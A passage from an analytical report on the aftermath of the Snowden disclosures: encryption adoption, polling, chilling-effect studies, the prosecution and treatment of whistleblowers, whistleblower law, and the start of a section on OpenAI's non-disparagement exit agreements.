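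Snowden may have helped bring about some of these causes, so subtracting all of them could understate his effect. Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked on Chrome, write that the industry's campaign for HTTPS arose after surveillance and tampering became public knowledge. If the disclosures helped persuade Google to change its rankings or the White House to issue its policy, then the encryption that followed is partly an effect of the disclosures, though nobody has measured how large that part is.

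In April 2016, James Clapper, still the director of national intelligence, said the disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Asked for the basis, he cited the NSA and said that what it had "forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago" had already arrived, according to The Intercept's *Spy Chief Complains That Edward Snowden Sped Up Spread of Encryption* (2016). Taken literally, this means that in 2013 the NSA predicted a level of encryption for 2020 that was reached by 2016, which would be an acceleration of four years.

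Even four years is a doubtful measure of Snowden's influence. Clapper did not say which kinds of encryption the forecast covered, and the NSA has not published it. He also attributed the whole gap between forecast and reality to the leaks, although the NSA may have failed to foresee free certificates or WhatsApp's plans. He had a reason to emphasise the harm, since he was blaming Snowden for making it harder to monitor terrorists. His claim is reasonable evidence that the NSA noticed encryption spreading faster than it expected, but not that Snowden was responsible for seven years of progress.

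### Lost sales

Fear of losing foreign customers gave companies a strong commercial motive. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that US cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. The lower figure assumed that they would lose about 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one 20%. ITIF drew on an industry survey in which 10% of foreign respondents had cancelled a project with a US provider, but it was too early to observe any loss of market share. The research firm Forrester suggested that the damage could reach $180 billion if it spread to domestic customers and to providers in other countries.

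Some customers left, and others demanded new arrangements. The German government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon, citing surveillance concerns. In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud service in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary would control access to the data, so that Microsoft could not hand it over on its own. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018, which suggests that few foreign customers would accept the extra cost and missing features.

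Later assessments of the losses disagreed. In 2015, Forrester concluded that they would be much smaller than it had first suggested, while ITIF, counting the technology sector more broadly, said they would probably far exceed $35 billion. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, but it might have grown even faster without the disclosures. Market share is more informative. Synergy Research Group found that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell by about half between 2017 and 2022, so if customers moved to European companies after 2013, the effect didn't last.

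Forecasts of lost business may have mattered more than the actual losses, because executives had to act before they knew how customers would behave. Encryption was something they could show nervous buyers. In December 2013 eight companies, including Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, formed a coalition to lobby for limits on surveillance. Microsoft also spent more than four years fighting a US warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, until Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which made clear that such warrants cover data held abroad.

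### What the companies kept collecting

The companies did much less about the data they gathered for themselves. They didn't need anyone's permission to collect less, just as they didn't need it to encrypt their own cables, but advertising depended on the data. Google's advertising revenue rose from about $51 billion in 2013 to about $265 billion in 2024. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much data a company collects, but in September 2024 Federal Trade Commission staff reported that large social media and video companies conducted "vast surveillance" of their users.

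In April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting messages so that it could not read them, but in August it announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account information with Facebook, its owner, partly to improve advertising. In 2017 Google stopped scanning Gmail messages to personalise adverts, but it continued to use people's searches and other activity for this purpose.

This contrast supports the idea that companies acted fastest where surveillance harmed them and they could stop it alone. Being able to act alone was evidently not enough to make them act quickly when the practice earned them money. The comparison rests on only a few cases, though, and the companies' quickest fixes were also among their cheapest.

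Because companies kept the data, governments also still had ways to get it. The US government could use PRISM orders to obtain anything a company could read, and agencies could buy some information without an order. In a report ODNI released in June 2023, its advisers found that US intelligence agencies were buying large amounts of commercial data. They warned that this data could reveal people's movements and associations in detail that once required targeted surveillance.

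## Snowden, public opinion and private behaviour

When Apple and WhatsApp turned on encryption by default, their users gained protection without doing anything. The spread of encryption is therefore poor evidence of what the public thought of the surveillance, or of whether people tried to avoid it. Polls are better evidence of opinion. For behaviour, researchers have both people's own accounts and records of what they searched for, read and installed, but the two don't match very well.

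### Approval of the surveillance

Pew Research Center ran its first survey from 6 to 9 June 2013, while the first stories were still coming out. In that survey, 56% of Americans thought the NSA's tracking of phone records was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism, and 41% did not (Pew Research Center, *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic*, 2013). Days later, Pew Research Center (2013) asked instead whether people approved of the government collecting phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts", and 48% approved and 47% disapproved.

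Much of that difference probably came from the question, which now covered internet data and asked whether people approved of the programme, not just whether they found it acceptable. In July Pew tested the effect of wording by giving random groups different descriptions of the programme. The collection was favoured by 37% of people when the description mentioned court approval and 25% when it did not.

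Answers to questions about privacy in general were just as sensitive to wording. Talking Points Memo's *56 Percent Of Americans Say Phone Tracking Is Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* reported that 62% of people in the first June survey said it was more important to investigate terrorist threats than to protect privacy. Seven months later, seven in ten said they should not have to give up privacy to be safe, according to Naharnet's *Poll*, a news report on a Pew survey. Only the first question required people to choose between investigating threats and protecting privacy.

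Pew asked its approval question at least three times in the first eight months. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a narrower one in 2011 and 2021.

| Survey | Practice described | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June 2013 | Collecting phone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts | 48% | 47% |
| Pew, July 2013 | Same | 50% | 44% |
| Pew, January 2014 | Same | 40% | 53% |
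| AP-NORC, 2011 | Reading emails between people outside the US without a warrant | 47% | 30% |
| AP-NORC, 2021 | Same | 27% | 46% |

Approval fell by 10 points between July and January. Each Pew poll covered about 1,500 people, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. The shift was real but modest, given seven months of prominent news coverage. The AP-NORC shift is larger, but its two surveys were ten years apart and the September 11 attacks were less recent by the second, so it is weak evidence of Snowden's effect on opinion.

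Support among Republicans and Democrats also moved sharply in opposite directions, which the totals hid. In January 2006, a few weeks after the New York Times exposed President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, a Washington Post and ABC News poll found that 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats considered it acceptable. In the first June 2013 survey, with President Obama in office, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats said the same of the phone records programme. Only the first programme involved listening to calls, but if the second had simply seemed milder, support should have risen in both parties. Many people evidently judged surveillance partly by who was president. Wittes (2014) pointed out in *Americans Oppose NSA Programs* that Republicans were still the more critical party in January 2014.

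Views of Snowden moved less than views of the NSA. In June 2013, 49% told Pew that his disclosures served the public interest and 44% that they harmed it. In January 2014 the figures were 45% and 43%, according to *Poll* (2014), a report on the survey. Pew Research Center's *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) shows that most Americans wanted the government to prosecute him, even in the survey where most disapproved of the programmes he had exposed.

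### What people said they had changed

*Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015), also from Pew, is the main survey of behaviour. It covered 475 adults in the winter of 2014–15, and 87% of them had heard of the surveillance programmes. Of those, 34% had taken at least one step to shield their information (Los Angeles Times, *Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds*, 2015), which is 30% of all adults.

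A quarter of those who had heard of the programmes said they had adopted stronger passwords. In an interview for WFDD's *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*, Madden added that 17% had changed their privacy settings on social media, 15% had avoided certain apps and 14% had spoken more in person. Few had turned to encryption or other advanced tools. Some told the researchers they did not want to look suspicious, and others said they lacked the expertise or time.

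Most of these steps offered little protection against the NSA. A better password, for example, makes no difference when the government orders Google to hand over an account. Avoiding an app or talking face to face could help, but fewer people did either.

Pew also asked how far people had changed their use of email, search engines, phones and similar technology. Of those aware of the programmes, 12% said they had changed at least one habit "a great deal", and 25% at least "somewhat" (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, 2015). Younger adults were more likely than older ones to have changed something. The parties hardly differed, even though they had differed so much on approval.

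These figures probably overstate Snowden's effect. Respondents had to remember what they had changed and why, and there was no earlier measurement to compare with their answers. Someone who chose a longer password after a news story about hackers could easily have counted that as a response to Snowden.

### What people looked up

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used records, many of them from Microsoft, instead of relying on people's memories. It compared Bing searches, web page visits and the use of privacy tools, mostly in the United States, in the three weeks before 6 June 2013 and the 30 weeks after it.

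The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. On the day Prince George was born that July, searches for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points. Visits to privacy-related pages rose 4% in the first week and then fell below their earlier level, although news coverage stayed high for all 30 weeks.

Few people took up new tools either. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, gained at most 15,000 American users. This rise of about 10% was significant only in the third to fifth weeks. Worldwide, Tor's user base grew about fivefold in the summer and autumn of 2013, but Preibusch attributes the September surge to criminals misusing the network.

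Three weeks is a short baseline, and Preibusch could not always rule out seasonal effects. Some of his data came only from people who had agreed to share their browsing history, and they may care less about privacy than others do. Anyone who left Bing for a more private search engine would have disappeared from his search data. Even so, the study is good evidence that most Americans did not start protecting themselves, though it cannot show whether they began to avoid certain subjects.

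Lawyers call that kind of avoidance a chilling effect, in which people give up something lawful, such as reading about terrorism, because they fear someone is watching. The activists in *Laird v. Tatum* had alleged such an effect, and after Snowden's disclosures, researchers tried to measure it in what people read and searched for.

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, some were embarrassing but harmless, and the rest were among the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on several measures, including how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government.

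Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause such trouble fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. In the United States, the fall was mainly in these terms. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms. A year earlier, Tucker had put the American fall at around 5% (Wittes, 2014, *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*), so the size of the effect depends on the version of the study and the comparison used.

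Google publishes search volumes only as an index, so Marthews and Tucker could not calculate how many fewer searches people made. A term's index can also fall because people search more for other things. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, accepted that there had been a small, definite change but called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

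### The Wikipedia study

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) added up the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched the terrorism keywords on the same government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. If the event had an effect, the second line should start lower or higher than the first one was heading, or have a different slope. In simplified form:

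views = starting level + (trend × month) + jump + (change in trend × months since the event)

The last two terms apply only after June 2013. Penney left out the article on Hamas, which normally had about 72,000 views a month but reached 1.2 million during the Gaza war of July 2014. For the other 47 articles, he found that views had been rising by about 41,000 a month. They then dropped by about 694,000, or 24% of the May total, and kept falling by about 26,000 a month. With the Hamas article included, the immediate drop was over 30%, but the change in trend was no longer statistically significant.

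Not all of that drop can be a chilling effect, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month. Subtracting this leaves a drop of about 10 points.

Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles he could use with 23 about domestic security agencies, which should have worried readers less. Views fell by 26% for the first group and about 19% for the second. Penney describes the second drop as not statistically significant, but his table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. When he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the drops became 25% and 7%, and the second was no longer significant. The gap between the groups is therefore about 7 points without the correction and 18 with it. Views of a third group, on infrastructure, barely fell.

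The study became evidence in *Wikimedia v. NSA*, a lawsuit over the NSA's tapping of internet cables. Salzberg criticised it in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), written for the Justice Department. He objected that views of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Excluding the Hamas article, total views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. He also argued that Penney's model assumed a break in June, and that assuming one in May instead would "prove" that date just as well.

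In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney compared breaks in March, April, May and June, and June fitted best in 46 of 48 tests. This reasonably answers the claim that any date would do. But because the tests only compare one break with another, they don't rule out a temporary surge of interest after the bombing that had faded by June, which could produce a similar pattern. However, the result held when Penney removed the two articles that Salzberg had linked most closely to the bombing.

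Salzberg and Penney also disagreed about how long the effect lasted. Salzberg found that by 2015 the articles' average views had returned to roughly their earlier peaks. Penney replied that the two sets of figures could not be compared, because the later ones included readers on mobile phones and his own did not. Leaving out those readers also affects his original study, since a gradual move to phones would have made readership seem to decline after June 2013, although a sudden drop is harder to explain that way.

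The ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA* records that the case ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The courts never ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful.

Together, Penney's results and the Google study make a small chilling effect in the summer of 2013 likely, but the evidence that it lasted is much weaker. The surveillance had been running for years, so people were reacting to learning about it. If some of them read less about terrorism as a result, both the disclosure and the surveillance contributed to that harm.

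### Whether opinion drove the reform

On 24 July 2013 the House came within 12 votes of cutting off money for the bulk collection of phone records, at a time when more Americans approved of the programme than disapproved. Democrats voted for the cut by 111 to 83 and Republicans against it by 134 to 94, although Democratic voters were more supportive of the NSA. The public had turned against the programme by the time Congress ended it in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, but the 2013 vote doesn't fit very well with the idea that voters forced the change.

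Members of Congress could also have cited polls in 2015 to support either vote on Section 215, the law behind the phone records collection. In the last days of May, as the law was about to expire, a CNN poll found that 61% of Americans wanted Congress to renew it. A poll that month for the ACLU, which was campaigning for limits, found that 60% wanted the Patriot Act modified.

Surveillance also mattered little to most voters. Half of Americans had heard nothing about Obama's January 2014 speech on reforming the NSA, and another 41% had heard only a little. According to Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA*, Google searches about the agency soon fell to about a fifth of their peak and were far more concentrated in Washington than in any other city. Mark Udall, one of the Senate's best-known critics of the NSA, lost his seat that November. His defeat is weak evidence because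 Democrats generally did badly that year, but his position on surveillance evidently wasn't enough to keep him in office.

Public opinion probably still helped in a weaker way. If a large majority had strongly supported the programme, voting to end it would have been risky, especially after a terrorist attack. Because the public was divided and mostly not paying attention, legislators were free to respond to those who cared more, including technology companies and civil liberties groups. But they had been about as free in the summer of 2013, and bulk collection continued for another two years. The appeals court's ruling and the expiry date put far more pressure on Congress in 2015 than any change in the polls.

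## What disclosure cost the people who made it

Some of the insiders who exposed secret programmes went to prison or into exile, while others suffered no recorded loss. The table covers nine of the best-known cases.

| Person | What they disclosed | Channel | Charge | Sentence and time served | Career and money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Ellsberg | The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War | Senators, then newspapers | Espionage Act, theft, conspiracy | None, because the case collapsed in 1973 | End of his career as a defence analyst |
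| William Binney and three fellow complainants | Waste on the NSA's Trailblazer system | Pentagon inspector general | None | None | FBI raids on their homes; Binney lost his clearance and a consulting business |
| Thomas Drake | Waste at the NSA | Inspector general, then the Baltimore Sun | Ten felony counts, five under the Espionage Act | One year's probation for a misdemeanour | Lost his NSA career; near bankruptcy |
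| Thomas Tamm | Signs of wiretapping outside the normal court process | New York Times | None | None | FBI raid, legal debts, public censure as a lawyer |
| Mark Klein | AT&T documents about a secret NSA room | Digital-rights group and newspapers | None | None | Already retired; no known loss |
| Chelsea Manning | Military reports, diplomatic cables and videos | WikiLeaks | Military charges, including Espionage Act offences | 35 years, of which she served about seven | Dishonourable discharge, loss of pay |
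| Edward Snowden | NSA surveillance files | Journalists | Two Espionage Act counts and theft | Never tried | Exile in Russia; a judgment of over $5 million |
| Reality Winner | One NSA report on Russian interference in the 2016 election | The Intercept | One Espionage Act count | 63 months, of which she served about four years | Lost her job and clearance |
| Daniel Hale | Documents on the US drone programme | A reporter | Espionage Act and theft | 45 months; released in 2024 | Felony record, no more intelligence work |

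Prosecutors brought charges in six of the nine cases, but only Manning, Winner and Hale went to prison for what they disclosed.

### Drake, Manning and Snowden

FBI agents searched Drake's home in November 2007, and a grand jury indicted him in April 2010. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*. Investigators suspected him of giving classified information to a reporter, which he denied. The Federation of American Scientists noted that prosecutors never charged him with doing so. The Espionage Act counts accused him only of keeping documents.

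The case against Drake collapsed because the government would not disclose details of an NSA collection programme. The judge ruled that Drake could not defend himself without those details, so prosecutors withdrew the evidence about the programme. Other documents they had called classified were either marked "unclassified" or had since been declassified.

Days before his trial in June 2011, Drake pleaded guilty to exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, a misdemeanour. Judge Richard Bennett sentenced him to probation and 240 hours of community service but refused to impose a fine. Aftergood (2011) reported that Bennett compared the government's conduct to British tyranny before the American Revolution at the sentencing. The investigation was harder on Drake than the sentence. He had spent four years under threat, which nearly ended his marriage, according to Seven Days' *No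 Jail Time for Former Vermonter in Alleged Leak Probe*. Drake, who had been a senior executive, found work in an Apple shop.

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Baghdad, downloaded more than 250,000 diplomatic cables, several hundred thousand military reports and a video of an airstrike that killed civilians. In 2013, a court-martial acquitted her of aiding the enemy, a charge that carried a possible life sentence, but convicted her of most of the other charges.

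Manning's 35-year sentence was much longer than other sentences for leaks to the media. Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) lists sentences of 13 months for a State Department analyst, 20 months for an FBI translator and 42 months for a former CIA officer. Even Winner's 63 months, which the Justice Department described as the longest sentence a federal court had imposed for such a leak, was less than a sixth of Manning's. The size of Manning's disclosure and her trial in a military court explain some of the gap.

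President Obama commuted Manning's sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May. She then spent most of a year in jail in 2019 and 2020 for refusing to testify to a grand jury investigating WikiLeaks.

Snowden has avoided prison by staying abroad. The three charges filed against him in June 2013 carry up to ten years each, and prosecutors could add more. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow that month, after the United States cancelled his passport, and spent more than five weeks in the airport before Russia granted him asylum. He became a Russian citizen in 2022. He has said he would come home for a trial if he could tell the jury why he leaked the documents, which US law does not allow.

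Snowden lost his book earnings through contract law. He had signed secrecy agreements with the CIA and the NSA that required him to submit his writing for review before publication. He did not submit his memoir, *Permanent Record*, and the government sued him the day it came out in September 2019, though it didn't try to stop sales. A year later, a judge awarded the government more than $5.2 million from the book and his paid speeches. A 1980 Supreme Court decision about Frank Snepp, another former CIA employee, lets the government take an author's profits for skipping the review even if the book contains no secrets. A private company could imitate this penalty more easily than any other in the table.

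### What the Espionage Act requires

Prosecutors usually charge press sources under Section 793 of the Act. To convict someone of a leak, they must prove that:

- The information related to the national defence. Courts read this broadly, but the government must have kept the information closely held, and its release must be potentially damaging.
- The defendant gave it wilfully to someone not entitled to receive it. Wilfully keeping it can also be a crime.
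- If the charge concerns information rather than a physical document, the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Snowden is also charged under Section 798, which covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence and has the same maximum.

Prosecutors don't have to show that a leak did any harm, and a good motive doesn't help the defendant. Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a defence magazine and argued that he wanted to alert Americans to the Soviet threat. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988. The Congressional Research Service found that no court had ever acquitted a leaker on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure.

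*Implications of Our Post-Subpoena World* (2018), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, criticizes prosecutors for now using the Espionage Act, a law against spies, to jail journalists' sources. This is a fair criticism of the Act's breadth, but the Act punishes spies more severely than sources. People who pass defence information to a foreign government fall under Section 794, which allows life imprisonment and sometimes death.

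Because so many leaks fit Section 793, a leaker's fate depends heavily on whom prosecutors pursue. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts only one Espionage Act conviction for sharing information with the press in the 20th century. Seniority also seems to have helped. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave classified notebooks to his biographer, pleaded guilty in 2015 to a misdemeanour under another law, and received probation and a fine.

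The sentencing of John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser and later his critic, complicates that picture. On 4 December 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang gave him six months in prison for unlawfully keeping national-defence information, despite his $2.25 million payment to the government. Chuang said powerful people could not have a separate set of rules. Gosztola (2026), in *Espionage Act Now An Even Bigger Political Weapon*, sees the case as retribution. Both could be right, because a judge can apply the law evenly to a defendant whom prosecutors chose for political reasons.

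### Protection for people who report internally

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine, 2021) explains that authorised channels offered intelligence staff little protection for most of the period covered here. Legally, someone like Snowden was still expected to use them.

| Measure | What it added | Contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, 1998 | A route to Congress through an inspector general, but no protection from reprisal | Could use the route |
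| Presidential Policy Directive 19, 2012 | A ban on reprisals against employees, including through their security clearances | Not mentioned |
| Intelligence authorisation act for 2014 | The ban became law and covered reports to the intelligence committees | Not mentioned |
| Section 702 renewal, January 2018 | A similar ban for contractors | Covered |

Under the 1998 act, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" is credible and pass it to the agency head, who then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on protecting secrets. Courts cannot review how officials handled the complaint.

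The 2012 directive has a similar weakness. An inspector general who finds a reprisal can recommend a remedy, such as reinstatement, and the employee can appeal to an outside panel of inspectors general. The agency's head must consider what the inspector general or the panel recommends but can reject it. The protection against losing a clearance also gives the employee no right to sue, even though someone without a clearance usually can't do intelligence work.

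As a contractor, Snowden could have sent a complaint through the 1998 route in 2013, but he would have had no specific protection if Booz Allen Hamilton had then dismissed him. Congress gave contractors that protection almost five years later, in the law that renewed one of the programmes he had exposed. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, contractors can now also seek an outside review of an alleged reprisal. None of these protections covers leaks to the press.

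In 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the advice of government lawyers. Atkinson then told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed. They received it in late September, about three weeks after the deadline, and the House impeached Trump that December. The complaint reached Congress only because Atkinson was willing to disagree with his superiors, and Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

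### Whether the law should allow a defence

The case for punishing leakers strictly starts with the fact that nobody elected them. About five million Americans held security clearances in 2013. If each of them could release whatever they sincerely thought the public should know, no ally or informant could trust the government with a secret. An insider may also misunderstand what they have seen, as Klein probably did when he guessed which programme the AT&T room served. Insiders who take files in bulk may expose people and operations unconnected to any abuse. Most of Manning's documents revealed no serious American wrongdoing. On this view, elected officials and judges should decide what stays secret, and insiders who disagree can complain through an authorised channel or accept the penalty.

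One reply is that those officials and judges had often failed. In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2014) points out that the FISA court approved the bulk collection of phone records for seven years, apparently without once considering whether it was constitutional. Another reply is that senior officials routinely plant secrets in the press and rarely face charges, so a rule that no individual may decide what to disclose applies mainly to junior people.

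The constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel, who represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, preferred to leave the conflict unresolved. He called it "a disorderly situation surely," in a passage quoted by McCraw and Gikow (2013), but thought that settling it would sacrifice either privacy or public debate. This arrangement depended on both sides holding back, so it became much harder to defend once the government began prosecuting sources regularly.

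Benkler proposes writing a defence into law. Defendants would have to show that they reasonably believed they were exposing a substantial violation of law or a systemic failure, took reasonable steps to limit the harm, and used a channel likely to inform the public. Prosecutors could defeat the defence by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and outweighed the benefit. General damage to diplomatic relations would not be enough.

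Benkler tests the proposal on 22 past cases. Tamm and Ellsberg would qualify easily. Morison would not, because his photographs exposed no wrongdoing. Manning disclosed too much material unrelated to any abuse, so the public value of the rest should only have reduced her sentence. Snowden would qualify overall, although Benkler thinks his disclosures about how the NSA breaks into individual targets' computers would probably have failed the test on their own.

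Under the proposal, a change in the law by Congress after a disclosure would conclusively prove that the discloser's belief had been reasonable. But Congress ended bulk collection partly because Section 215 was about to expire, and a defendant's freedom should not depend on when a law expires. Evidence that a significant part of the public objected would also help the defendant, but the results of polls about the NSA varied with the wording of the question.

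Secret evidence is a harder problem. Benkler proposes that judges normally dismiss a case if the government insists on withholding relevant documents. This might help people like Drake, but it could also favour defendants who took the most sensitive files, because the government would least want to discuss those in court. Benkler makes an exception where the government can prove imminent harm, though prosecutors might have to reveal a good deal to prove it.

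A criminal defence would also not have helped Binney's group, because prosecutors never charged them. Benkler acknowledges this and wants people to be able to sue over abusive investigations. The law professor Heidi Kitrosser has proposed a simpler test, in which courts would weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harm. But Congress has shown little interest even in more modest reforms, according to Thoelecke. Requiring judges to weigh a disclosure's public value at sentencing might be a more realistic first step. Leaking would remain illegal, but a judge could sentence Hale differently from someone who sold the same documents.

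### Retaliation in private companies

Employees of private companies rarely face prison for exposing their employer, but they often lose their jobs. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), which studied how frauds at large US companies came to light. Employees revealed 19% of the cases, more than industry regulators (16%) or the media (14%).

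The version published in 2010 covered 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. This figure comes from a small group, because employees revealed at most about 40 of the frauds and some of those employees stayed anonymous. The study also included only frauds serious enough to become public, and it relied on the employees' own accounts of what happened to them. Its 82% is somewhat higher than Beri and Baker's 57–67%.

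Surveys of ordinary employees cover far more people and include reports that never left the company. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, surveyed about 6,400 American workers in 2013, and 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. In its 2020 survey the figure was 79%. Changes in the survey probably explain part of such a large increase, though workplaces may also have become harsher. Employees can also mistake an unrelated setback for retaliation, or fail to notice that a manager has passed them over. The surveys support the claim that retaliation is common, but they don't establish any single rate.

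Finance also differs from intelligence work in that the government pays people to report. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports Berger and Lee's estimate that the law reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12–22%. An award can compensate for a lost career, but only if the company has broken a law that the regulator enforces. It would not help someone at an AI developer who gave up equity to warn about a risk that was still legal.

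### The effect on other insiders

Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of these cases. People who decide against a disclosure leave no record, and Benkler found no robust evidence that leaks had become more or less common overall. In 2014, Human Rights Watch and the ACLU published interviews with 46 US journalists, many of whom said that officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters. The officials feared surveillance as well as prosecution, and the interviews don't show how much each contributed to their reluctance.

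Harsh sentences did not stop everyone. Hale leaked documents after Manning had received a 35-year sentence, and Winner did so in 2017. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax agency, gave President Trump's tax records to the New York Times and those of thousands of wealthy people to ProPublica. An appeals court upheld his five-year sentence in July 2026 (Stoll, *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*, 2026). That October, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, and accused him of passing intelligence reports to a journalist (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026).

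The chance of getting caught may deter people more than the length of the sentence. Prosecutors once needed a reporter to name a source, but they convicted Obama-era leakers without that evidence, according to *Implications of Our Post-Subpoena World*. In Winner's case, NSA records showed that only six people had printed the report, and she was the only one whose work computer showed email contact with the news site.

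Punishing internal complainants may have encouraged larger leaks. Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. He had watched Drake and Binney's group complain to an inspector general and then face FBI raids. His explanation is self-serving, since it excuses his decision to bypass internal channels, but it is plausible. DeVine warns that employees who don't trust the official process are more likely to stay silent or take classified information elsewhere.

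### Cost and reform

The people punished most severely were generally not the ones whose disclosures led to the most change. Manning received by far the longest sentence, yet Congress passed no major reform in response to her disclosures. Tamm helped expose the warrantless wiretapping. That exposure led to new surveillance laws, and the Justice Department dropped its investigation of him in 2011. Drake faced 35 years in prison over documents related to a wasteful computer system. Christopher Pyle, whose article prompted the Army to cut back its domestic spying in 1970, was not prosecuted and went to work for the Senate subcommittee investigating the Army.

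Snowden's case is the main one that combined severe personal consequences with large reform. The size of a disclosure may explain both, because a large collection of documents gives courts and legislators more to act on and prosecutors more to charge. But Manning's disclosure was also enormous and did not lead to comparable reform, and nine famous cases are too few and too unusual to measure a correlation.

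There is also little reason to expect penalties to correspond closely to the reforms a disclosure produces. A jury in an Espionage Act case does not consider whether the disclosure improved the law, and the reform may come years after the verdict. Penalties depend more on whether investigators can trace the documents, whether the source had a clearance, and how aggressively the current administration pursues leaks. Klein had no clearance and his documents were unclassified, which probably protected him far more than anything his disclosure achieved.

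## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

Most employees of AI developers don't handle state secrets, so the Espionage Act poses little threat to them. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

### How the agreements worked

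OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, which vested, or became theirs, over time. People who left had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose that equity. A general release is normally a promise by both sides not to sue each other, so someone who read their original contract closely might not have seen a reason to worry. But according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's release also contained a non-disparagement clause, a broad "noninterference" clause and a confidentiality clause that covered the release itself.

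Kelsey Piper reported for Vox, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that OpenAI's exit agreement banned criticism of the company for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2017. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, anyone who signed was also personally liable, without limit, for later harm to the company's finances or reputation.

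Because the agreement was secret, people who had signed it could not warn new recruits. Departing employees also had little time to get advice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. OpenAI controlled access to the yearly events at which people could sell their equity, so a former employee might keep their equity but be unable to sell it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He says that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to put more effort into safety, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling colleagues he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald.

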